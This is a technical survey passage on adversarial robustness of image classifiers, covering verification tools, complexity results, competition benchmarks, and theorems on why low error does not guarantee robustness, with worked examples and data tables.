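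For digital images, the obvious minimal step is one grey level in one pixel, since no image lies in between. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has up to 3³⁰⁷² neighbours within one level, or more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, so DLV simplifies the search on real images. On the digits, it varies at most 150 of the 21,632 coordinates in the first hidden layer. It splits these into groups of five and treats the groups as independent, which replaces one problem of size 2¹⁵⁰ with 30 problems of size 2⁵. Huang and colleagues also say that checking whether a set of steps is minimal is generally intractable for a deep network. They loosen the rule that links the steps of one layer to those of the next, because the exact rule made the steps too small to be computationally practical.

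On real images, a "safe" verdict means only that DLV found no class change among the steps it tried. For one photograph of a street sign, VGG16's classification did not change when DLV varied 20,000 of the 3,211,264 coordinates in the second layer, which is weak evidence of robustness and not a certificate. For another, changing 6,346 coordinates was enough to change the classification to "bird house".

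DLV performed respectably, but not best, when used only to search for adversarial examples. On 500 digits, following a single path per image, it changed the class of 98% with an average L2 distance of 0.27, on the paper's own scale. A heuristic that uses derivatives to pick the most influential pixels changed 99% at an average distance of 0.11, which gives a much tighter upper bound on the robustness radius. DLV took one or two minutes per digit on a laptop, and up to 20 minutes for a colour image. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of features, and Huang and colleagues call the computation prohibitive for larger images.

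Wu and colleagues replace the minimality condition with a limit on how fast the network's confidence can change (its Lipschitz constant). If a score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the class cannot change within 1.6 of a grid point where the score is 8. A fine enough grid therefore determines the radius up to an error that depends on the spacing. The grid is too large to check point by point, so their program treats the task as a game in which one player picks a group of pixels and the other picks the change. A randomised tree search lowers the upper bound on the radius while a second search raises the lower bound, so the user can stop at any time and still have an interval that contains the radius.

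### Why exact computation is hard

Part of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in these methods. A network built from a logic puzzle shows this. In the puzzle, called satisfiability, one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C", is true. The network has one input per variable, ranging from 0 for false to 1 for true. Each clause has a ReLU unit, which for this example is max(b − a − c, 0). It equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each variable also has a term, which for A is a − max(2a − 1, 0). This is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The score is minus the sum of all these terms, and the class is "solved" if the score is zero or more.

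The score reaches zero only at a solution of the puzzle. The inputs between 0 and 1 are exactly those within an L-infinity distance of 0.5 from the point (0.5, …, 0.5), which the network classifies as "not solved". The network is therefore robust at that point for ε = 0.5 if and only if the puzzle has no solution. Any program that always decided robustness quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. VNN-COMP includes 100 problems of this kind, each a network with one hidden layer.

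*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Reachability asks whether some input in a given set leads to an output in a given set, and *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that every local robustness question can be turned into a reachability question. NP-complete means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast method for finding answers would also give a fast method for every other problem with quickly checkable answers. Earlier proofs had a gap because their networks also accepted fractional inputs that matched no choice of true and false. The 2021 paper repairs this gap and shows that the problem stays hard with a single layer. It also traces the difficulty to the ReLU units rather than the input values. This fits the constraint encoding, where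 a linear program can solve what remains once every unit is fixed as active or inactive. A follow-up, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that answers remain quick to check for any activation function made of linear pieces.

Approximating the answer can be hard too. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that estimating the worst-case output to within some fixed error is NP-hard for certain very narrow networks applied repeatedly to their own output. Rounding can also make verification harder. For quantised networks, which store their numbers in a few bits, some verification problems are PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe puts them outside NP.

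### What complete verifiers can handle

These results concern the worst case, and many real questions are easier. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves a property or finds a counterexample. Most of the best ones combine bound propagation with branch and bound. The earlier one-unit network, with score x + 4 − 6·max(x − 1, 0), shows how this works when checking robustness at 0 for ε = 1.5. For x between −1.5 and 1.5, the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at least −1.5 + 4 − 3 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove robustness, because it combines the lowest x with an output that occurs only at the highest x. The verifier then branches on whether the unit is off or on. If it is off, x is at most 1 and the score, x + 4, is at least 2.5. If it is on, x is at least 1 and the score, 10 − 5x, is also at least 2.5. The score is positive in both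 cases, so the verifier has certified that ρ is at least 1.5.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit with sloping lines instead of fixed ranges, which would settle this example without branching. In a large network, the lines leave slack at every undecided unit, and this slack adds up, so the program has to branch many times. Each run gives a yes-or-no result for one ε. To find ρ, one can repeatedly halve the interval that contains it. If an adversarial example lies 16 grey levels away, four runs narrow ρ down to within one level, provided that every run finishes.

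Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later the competition had 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN decided 94% of that year's 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second. The table gives the best result on six of the benchmarks, leaving out one doubtful result on the vision transformers.

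| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, larger photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 178 of 200 |
| VGG16, general photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |
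| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| German traffic signs, one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |

The ACAS Xu problems once took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within the time limit. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since α,β-CROWN decided every VGG16 problem but only 61.5% of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The VGG16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and 15 of the 18 took under half a minute. Changing one pixel probably can't switch most units between active and inactive, however large the network is. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets and removed the images that were easiest to verify, so the share of problems decided would probably be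 higher for ordinary images.

All 36 decisions on the traffic signs were counterexamples, so no tool proved robustness for any sign, even though the smallest change in the set was one grey level per pixel.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, at about a second each in the published timings. This result is hard to assess because the α,β-CROWN team filtered out images with known adversarial examples when it built the set, so a program that always answered "robust" would rarely have been shown to be wrong. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

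When a verifier can't decide every image in a test set, the share of images that are classified correctly and robustly is known only as a range. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with methods that make robustness easier to certify. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided, about 5%. One of the CIFAR-10 networks, tested at ε = 2/255, was provably correct and robust on 66.0% of the images, with 6.6% undecided, so the true share is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the same network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The narrower network has the higher certified score, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be the more robust one.

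A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that issues it. In the main track, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in rounded arithmetic, so the results can differ close to a decision boundary. A counterexample can easily be checked by running the network on it, but there is no such check yet for a claim of robustness. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require tools to output proofs.

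## Why low risk does not imply pointwise robustness

A low test error, however low, does not guarantee a large robustness radius, because test error depends only on how the classifier labels the test images, while the radius at an image depends on how it labels all nearby inputs. Such a guarantee would save a lot of computation, since measuring test error takes one run of the classifier per image and bounding a single radius can take a verifier several minutes.

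| | Risk, R(f) | Robustness radius, ρ(f, x) |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | the classifier, the true labels and the distribution of inputs | the classifier, one input and the choice of norm |
| How other inputs count | in proportion to their probability | only the nearest one with a different class counts, however improbable it is |
| Stays the same if | f changes only on a set of probability zero | the true labels or the distribution change |

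*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) averages ρ(f, x), measured in the L2 norm, over the distribution of inputs. This average depends on f and the distribution but, like ρ(f, x), not on the true labels.

### Small sets with little probability

We can change any classifier for 32 by 32 pixel colour images so that, for each training image, it assigns a different class to a copy in which one of the 3,072 numbers differs by one grey level. If none of these copies is itself a training image, the empirical risk stays the same. The risk rises by at most the probability that a new image exactly matches one of the copies, which is practically zero. But the robustness radius at every training image is now one grey level, the smallest possible value.

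A somewhat larger set of changes to the classifier lowers the radius almost everywhere. The modified classifier numbers the pixel values from 1 to 3,072, multiplies each value by its number, and divides the sum by 6,145. If the remainder is zero, it switches the image to another class. Otherwise it keeps the original output. Changing value number k by one grey level moves the remainder by k, so one such change can bring any remainder to zero. If the remainder is 500, for example, lowering value number 500 by one is enough. Nearly every image therefore has an adversarial example one grey level away (the exceptions are mainly images where the value that needs changing is already at 0 or 255). Yet only about one image in 6,145 changes class. On the 12,630 test images of the traffic-sign benchmark, this would add about two mistakes and lower the top accuracy from 99.71% to 99.69%.

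Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe an extreme case: a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from a continuous distribution is irrational with probability one, so the risk is zero. But every number has misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so the radius is zero everywhere. A computer stores only rational numbers, so a program that applied this rule would always be wrong. Szegedy and colleagues had compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, suggesting that they lie in "pockets" of very low probability near almost every test image. Tanay and Griffin object that this comparison doesn't explain why training would produce such pockets.

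Noisy labels are one reason a classifier with low risk can lack pointwise robustness. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) studies classifiers that interpolate, meaning they reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. Such a classifier outputs the wrong class in a small basin around each mislabelled example. The paper proves that if every input has some chance of a wrong label, then as the training set grows, the total probability of these basins can shrink to zero even as they come within any chosen distance of every input. The proof covers the set of inputs with finitely many small balls and draws enough examples that every ball probably contains a mislabelled one. In thousands of dimensions, this takes so many balls that any real image collection is far too small to approach the limit the theorem describes.

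Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show a similar effect in regression rather than classification, with only 80 training examples. They fitted a smooth curve to noisy values of x³ − x. They then made a second predictor that differs from the curve only at the 80 training inputs, where it jumps to within 0.3 of the observed value. On new inputs, both had a median squared error of 0.072. When an adversary could move each new input by up to 0.05, the error rose to 0.158 for the curve and 0.489 for the altered predictor. The inputs ranged from −2 to 2, so the adversary could reach about two of the 80 jumps on average. More training data would put more jumps within reach. Peng and Yang also prove that narrow, smooth spikes in place of the jumps have much the same effect.

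A risk of exactly zero would rule out most of these cases for a neural network. A network's scores change continuously, so any adversarial example that is not on the boundary is surrounded by a small region that the network assigns to the same wrong class. If real inputs can fall anywhere in that region, the region has positive probability and adds to the risk. A network with zero risk can therefore still have adversarial examples, but only where real inputs do not occur. Such places make up most of the space of images, since almost no point in it looks like a photograph.

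### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi and colleagues give an example of this kind. The inputs are square images with d pixels, each showing one line. The line has value 1 on a background of 0. If the line is vertical, every pixel is then raised by a small offset a, and if it is horizontal, every pixel is lowered by a. With d = 4 and a = 0.05 there are only four images:

| Image | x₁ (top left) | x₂ (bottom left) | x₃ (top right) | x₄ (bottom right) | Linear score | Quadratic score |
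|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, left | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Vertical, right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Horizontal, top | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Horizontal, bottom | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.1 | −1 |

The linear rule's score is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1, which measures overall brightness. The quadratic rule's score is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, which factors into (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). A positive score means "vertical". Both rules classify all four images correctly, so both have zero risk.

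The weights of the linear rule have an L2 norm of 1, so the absolute value of the score is the distance to the boundary, and the radius is 0.1 at every image. For the vertical line on the left, the nearest boundary point is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the same image without the offset. If the pixel values drop any further, the rule outputs "horizontal", although a person would still see a vertical line.

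The offset doesn't affect the quadratic rule, because a number added to every pixel cancels in both differences. To change the class, one of the two factors has to fall from 1 to zero. The smallest change that does this lowers x₂ by 0.5 and raises x₃ by 0.5, and its length is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The result is (1.05, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05), which is halfway between a vertical line on the left and a horizontal line at the top, so a person might not know how to classify it either.

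The average radii are therefore 0.1 and 0.71, although the two rules have the same risk. A smoother loss than the 0/1 loss doesn't distinguish them either. Multiplying the linear score by ten changes no class and no radius, and it makes the scores on the four images 1 and −1, the same as those of the quadratic rule. Any loss computed from these scores, including cross-entropy, is then the same for both. In general the linear rule has a radius of √d·a, which can be arbitrarily small while the risk stays at zero. The risk changes only at a = 0, because then no linear classifier can separate the classes.

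Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the quadratic rule captures the essence of the task and the linear rule does not. That conclusion depends on how images other than the four labelled ones should be classified. If people had sorted the images by brightness, the four labels would be the same, but the linear rule would be right about the altered images and the quadratic rule wrong.

The converse fails too, since a constant classifier is robust everywhere but would be wrong on half of these images.

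### A ceiling for linear classifiers

No training method could have found a more robust linear rule that still classifies every line image correctly. This follows from a bound that Fawzi and colleagues prove for all linear classifiers. They derive it from a more general lemma, but the linear case can be proved in three steps. Suppose that two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common, that no input has a norm above M, and that f outputs the sign of w·x, with no bias. We can scale w to length 1 without changing any of the predicted classes.

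1. The radius at x is |w·x|. If f is right about x, this equals y(w·x). If f is wrong, it equals y(w·x) + 2|w·x|.
2. The extra term, 2|w·x|, is at most 2M and occurs with probability R(f). The average radius is therefore at most the average of y(w·x) plus 2M·R(f).
3. Let m₁ and m₋₁ be the mean inputs of the two classes. The average of y(w·x) is ½ w·(m₁ − m₋₁), which is at most ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖ because w has length 1.

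Together these give

average of ρ(f, x) ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖ + 2M·R(f).

With a bias term, the last term becomes 4M·R(f). In the line images, the mean vertical image is 0.55 at every pixel and the mean horizontal image is 0.45, so the means are 0.2 apart. At zero risk the upper bound is 0.1, and the brightness rule reaches it.

The bound holds no matter how the classifier was trained. If the class means are close together, every linear classifier with low risk has a small average radius. Fawzi and colleagues expect close class means to be common with images, because objects vary so much in position and shape that the averages of different classes look alike.

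But the bound is only an upper limit, so means that are far apart don't guarantee a large radius. Tanay and Griffin show that a linear classifier's radius can fall far below this limit if its boundary is tilted towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the decisions but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input. Tilting it from 10% to 99% changes about 2% of the decisions and brings it about sixty times closer.

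The bound still allows linear classifiers to be robust on some tasks. Tanay and Griffin also trained a linear classifier on images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. The class means differ by 1 in each of 5,000 pixels, so the upper bound on the radius is about 35. Nearly all of the classifier's weight was on the right half, so its radius is also about 35. The nearest image on the boundary has a grey right half, which a person would also find hard to classify.

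There is less evidence for nonlinear classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar upper bound for quadratic rules, based on the average products of pairs of pixels instead of the class means. For the four line images, this bound allows an average radius of 2.19, three times what the orientation rule achieves. They attribute adversarial examples to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. The two bounds are consistent with this, but a higher upper bound does not show that more flexible classifiers get closer to it, and the paper has no such bound for deep networks.

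Some theorems do cover every classifier, but they assume data unlike photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate one by Shafahi and colleagues for inputs in the cube where all n numbers lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that f assigns less than half of the cube to some class. Then the share of that class's inputs that f either misclassifies or puts within an L2 distance ε of a different output is at least

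1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class. For inputs spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the share is at least 99.3%. In 3,072 dimensions two random points are about 23 apart, so a distance of 1 is small, and even a classifier with zero risk would lack robustness almost everywhere.

However, photographs occupy only a tiny part of the cube. For photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed at 32 by 32 pixels, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that an average class fits into a box with a volume of about exp(−0.8 × 3,072). This makes U larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so the bound is far below zero and therefore uninformative. A robust and accurate classifier for such images may therefore exist, though the estimate doesn't prove it.

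### Random noise and the worst case

One cheap way to look for adversarial examples is to add random noise to x and see whether the class changes. Fawzi and colleagues calculated how well a linear classifier withstands this. They define a noise radius at x, which is the largest length η for which a random perturbation of that length changes the class with probability at most q. For any q below 1/12, the average noise radius lies between

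√d / √(2 ln(2/q)) and √d / √(1 − 12q)

times the average robustness radius. At q = 1% the limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. In 3,072 dimensions a linear classifier therefore tolerates random noise at least 17 times as long as the perturbation that an adversary needs.

The √d arises because only movement along the weight vector w changes a linear classifier's score, and random noise is equally likely to point in any direction. The squared entries of a random unit vector add up to 1, so its squared component along w averages 1/d, and the component's typical size is 1/√d. Nearly all of the noise therefore runs parallel to the boundary, while an adversary puts the whole perturbation along w. More exactly, noise of length η crosses a boundary at distance ρ with probability at most 2·exp(−dρ²/2η²). Setting this bound equal to q and solving for η gives the lower limit.

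For line images of 50 by 50 pixels with an offset of 0.002, about half a grey level, the brightness rule still has a radius of 0.1. Random noise of length 1, ten times the radius, changes its output about three times in ten million. A million random perturbations of that length would probably produce no change of class, and shorter ones would be even less likely to produce one. Random testing estimates a probability, as a test set does, but on noisy copies of x, so it tends to miss anything that has a low probability under the noise.

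Random noise can miss both small pockets of the wrong class and nearby flat boundaries, but for different reasons. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares the basins around mislabelled examples to raisins in a loaf of bread, which random perturbations miss but a targeted search finds easily. Noise misses these basins because they are small. The wrong class beyond a flat boundary can fill half the space, but noise still misses it because only a small component of the noise points towards it. Larger noise would eventually cross the flat boundary, but it could still miss the basins.

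The √d theorem compares noise with the worst case and doesn't imply that the worst-case radius shrinks as images get larger. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the length of the perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier grew almost in proportion, from 4.6 to 31, and the perturbation looked just as strong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did find a shrinkage relative to the image. They attacked a classifier built on CLIP, a large pretrained image network, using the seed photographs at different resolutions. Between 64 and 400 pixels a side, the perturbation length that was enough to fool it on 90% of images roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29, while the length of an image vector grows about sixfold. The mean squared change per pixel value therefore fell tenfold.

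### Fours and fives

Fawzi and colleagues tested their analysis on two real-image tasks, telling handwritten fours from fives and photographs of aeroplanes from those of cars. They scaled every image to an L2 norm of 1 and trained several support vector machines (SVMs), which fit a boundary with a wide gap to the training examples. The boundary can be flat (linear), follow a polynomial, or, with a radial basis function (RBF), bend around individual examples. A smaller width lets an RBF boundary bend more sharply. In the table, the radius is averaged over the training images, and the noise radius uses q = 1%.

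| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: radius | Digits: noise radius | Photographs: test error | Photographs: radius | Photographs: noise radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic SVM | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Cubic SVM | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 15.0% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| RBF SVM, width 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | – | 16.0% | 0.04 | – |
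| RBF SVM, width 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | – | 13.1% | 0.06 | – |

For scale, the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other class is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. The linear SVM gets 93% of the test digits right, but an adversary needs to move an image only a ninth of the distance to the other class to change the classifier's answer. The RBF SVM with width 0.1 makes the fewest mistakes and has the largest radius, 0.32. A boundary midway between neighbouring fours and fives would give a radius of about 0.36. The SVMs' radii come from a search, so they are only upper bounds.

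On the digits, the five classifiers rank in the same order by accuracy as by robustness, measured by radius. The comparison between the linear SVM and the rest is reliable, but the other four made only 5, 6, 10 and 11 mistakes on 1,000 test images, so their order by accuracy could easily be chance. On the photographs, accuracy and robustness are hardly connected. The quadratic SVM makes over a quarter fewer errors than the linear SVM, but its radius is about the same. Even the best classifier has a radius of less than a sixth of the distance between the classes.

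The bound for linear classifiers is loose on both tasks. For the digits, half the distance between the class means is 0.14 and the linear SVM has a training error of 4.8%, so even without a bias the bound is 0.14 + 2 × 0.048, or about 0.24. The measured radius is a third of that. For the photographs, the bound is 0.06 + 2 × 0.145 = 0.35, which is nearly the whole distance between the classes, while the measured radius is 0.04. Fawzi and colleagues attribute the linear SVM's fragility on the digits to the small distance between the means, but that distance alone limits robustness only for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

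The √d prediction fits the measurements much better. In high dimensions, the component of the noise along w is nearly normally distributed, so the noise radius at q = 1% should be about √d/2.33 times the robustness radius, or 12.0 times for the 784-pixel digits and 23.8 times for the photographs. The measured ratios for the linear SVM are about 12 and 24. The polynomial SVMs have similar ratios, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that neural networks tolerate much larger random noise than worst-case perturbations.

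Fawzi and colleagues also compared neural networks at equal accuracy. They trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, stopping early where necessary so that all three had an error of about 35%. The average radius, relative to image size, still rose clearly from one layer to two and slightly from two to three.

Accuracy and robustness can also move in opposite directions. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of weight decay. The test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then to 20%, while the average change per pixel needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14.

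## The assumption that nearby inputs share a class

The brightness rule for images of lines counts as fragile only because a person would still see a vertical line after the change. Pointwise robustness is therefore a sensible safety requirement only at inputs where the true labelling f* is constant throughout the neighbourhood. Whether this condition holds does not depend on the network.

### A region that a person would label uniformly

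Huang and colleagues assume that the image x is surrounded by a region that "incontrovertibly supports the decision", because a person could not tell the images in it apart and they must therefore share a true class. They remark that the type of classification problem usually suggests such a region, but for simplicity they use a ball.

No fixed ε can satisfy the assumption at every image, because the true class has to change somewhere between a handwritten 3 and an 8. For the same reason, no useful classifier is robust everywhere. The assumption can hold only at images more than ε from any change of class, and researchers who rely on it hope that real photographs are like that.

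Machine learning relied on a similar idea long before anyone studied adversarial examples. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, states the basic version, that if two inputs are close, their outputs should be close too. Without some such assumption, we could not generalise from a finite training set to new inputs. For semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled examples, the chapter restricts the assumption to close inputs in a high-density region, where inputs are common. Two inputs joined by a path through dense regions then probably share a class, and the boundary between classes should run where inputs are rare. For handwritten zeros and ones, an image on the boundary would probably be a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes.

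Most images in a ball around a photograph are ones that no camera would produce, such as the 80 sign with its specks. Huang and colleagues' assumption applies to these images, but the semi-supervised assumption does not. Exceptions to Huang and colleagues' assumption also matter more. A learning method can tolerate a few close pairs with different labels, since each reduces accuracy only slightly, but robustness as a safety requirement allows no exceptions. If one image in the ball has a different true class from x, a network that classifies x correctly can satisfy the requirement only by misclassifying that image.

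### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested a version of the assumption on four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from some of the ImageNet classes). They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. In each collection, they measured the smallest L-infinity distance between images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

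| Collection | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | r (half the smaller distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

In every case r is larger than the usual ε, though by only about 50% on SVHN. The SVHN training figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, which include a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet has a handful of similar cases.

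Yang and colleagues then prove that r-separated classes allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It gives each class i the score

s_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and, unlike the classifiers so far, picks the class with the lowest score. The proof has three steps:

1. Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any set by at most t, so each score changes by at most t/r. Each score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
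2. At a data point of class y, the score for y is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its score is at least 2.
3. A move shorter than r leaves the score for y below 1 and every other score above 1, so the class is still y.

The theorem counters earlier arguments that accuracy and robustness must conflict. In an example by Tsipras and colleagues, every accurate classifier lacks robustness, but noise makes the two classes overlap, so the data are not r-separated. The conflict in this example also requires ε to be at least the distance between the class means, which is far larger than the values used in image experiments.

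The "members" of a class in this proof are all the inputs of that class that can ever occur, and nobody has a complete list of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements cover only the images in the collections. The classes might be closer together with unlimited data, but Yang and colleagues argue that such close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

A more serious limitation is that the distances are weak evidence about the labels. If all the images in a collection are at least 2r apart, any labelling of them is r-separated, even a random one. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images of different classes is 0.212, so any two such images differ by at least 54 grey levels in at least one of their 3,072 numbers, which is hardly surprising for two separate photographs. The distances also don't show at what point between two images of different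 classes a person would start to see the second class, and that point need not be halfway.

### A bound for smooth generators

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a different model of the data. They suppose that a generator g produces the images. It takes a latent vector z, a list of d independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and turns it into an image g(z). The generator is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images with a robustness radius of at most η is at least

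1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%.

A simple case shows why the number of latent dimensions matters. Suppose the class depends only on whether the first latent number, z₁, is positive. The distance from z to the boundary is then |z₁|, which is below 2 about 95% of the time, however large d is. But the length of z is about √d. If L is 1 and images are about as long as their latent vectors, a change of length 2 is a fifth of the length of a typical image when d is 100, and a fiftieth when d is 10,000. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, when two classes are equally likely, no boundary has fewer latent vectors within a given distance of it than a flat one.

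The bound holds for any way of dividing images into classes, so it also holds for f*. If photographs came from a smooth generator with a large latent dimension d, the true class would change within a short distance of most of them, and the assumption that nearby inputs share a class would be false. The 2018 paper also reasons in the other direction, concluding that if people really do withstand small changes, no smooth generator with many latent dimensions can describe natural images.

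This bound and the theorem of Yang and colleagues have incompatible premises if the generator is continuous. Normally distributed latent vectors fill their whole space without gaps, so any path from the latent vector of a cat to that of a dog produces images on both sides of the class change that are arbitrarily close together. Such pairs never occur in r-separated data. The 2018 paper also allows generators that jump, but the bound then covers only distances larger than the jump. A generator that jumps by 2r between classes would be consistent with both results.

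The known facts about photographs don't settle which premise is closer to the truth. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the space. If people classify photographs robustly, then photographs must be concentrated in this way. But concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that concentrated classes can still lie next to each other, so the classes must also be separated to guarantee robustness.

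In practice the bound for smooth generators is loose. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with 100 latent dimensions to CIFAR-10 and calculated that a change of at most 10% of the typical image length can alter the class of at least a quarter of the generator's images. For the networks they tested, the corresponding figure was between 0.02% and 0.2%, so most of that fragility must come from the networks, not the data. They also note that bounds this large do not conflict with human robustness.

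### Changes inside the ball that alter the true class

Neither theorem establishes whether people would give every input in a ball the same label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for images in the ball that people label differently from x but the network labels the same. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples. A constant classifier is the extreme case, since its answer never changes when the true class does. A less obvious case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This makes it very robust to L-infinity perturbations, because most pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1. But it also erases any stroke drawn in a grey just below 0.5, which a person can plainly see, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to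 a 1.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how often this happens on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, found the one closest to the test digit, and moved the test digit towards it as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. The table gives the share of digits for which at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

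| Largest change per pixel | Altered by the program | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The same people agreed unanimously on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. Another version of the program limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It altered the class of 55% of the digits by changing about 26 of the 784 pixels.

These results show that r-separation implies little about labels. The measured distances on MNIST give an r of 0.37, yet a change of 0.3 can turn about a fifth of the digits into a different digit. MNIST lacks such images because its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset made the same way would not contain them.

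They also tested a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, it gives the correct label to every image within 0.4 of the digit. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but for many of these digits it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

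A different norm would not fully solve the problem. Under an ideal distance, every image of the same class as x would be closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, since one could then classify any image by its nearest labelled example. Under any other distance, there is some x for which an image of another class is closer than an image of the same class, so any ball around x that contains the same-class image also contains the other one. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, while random noise with the same L2 norm is invisible.

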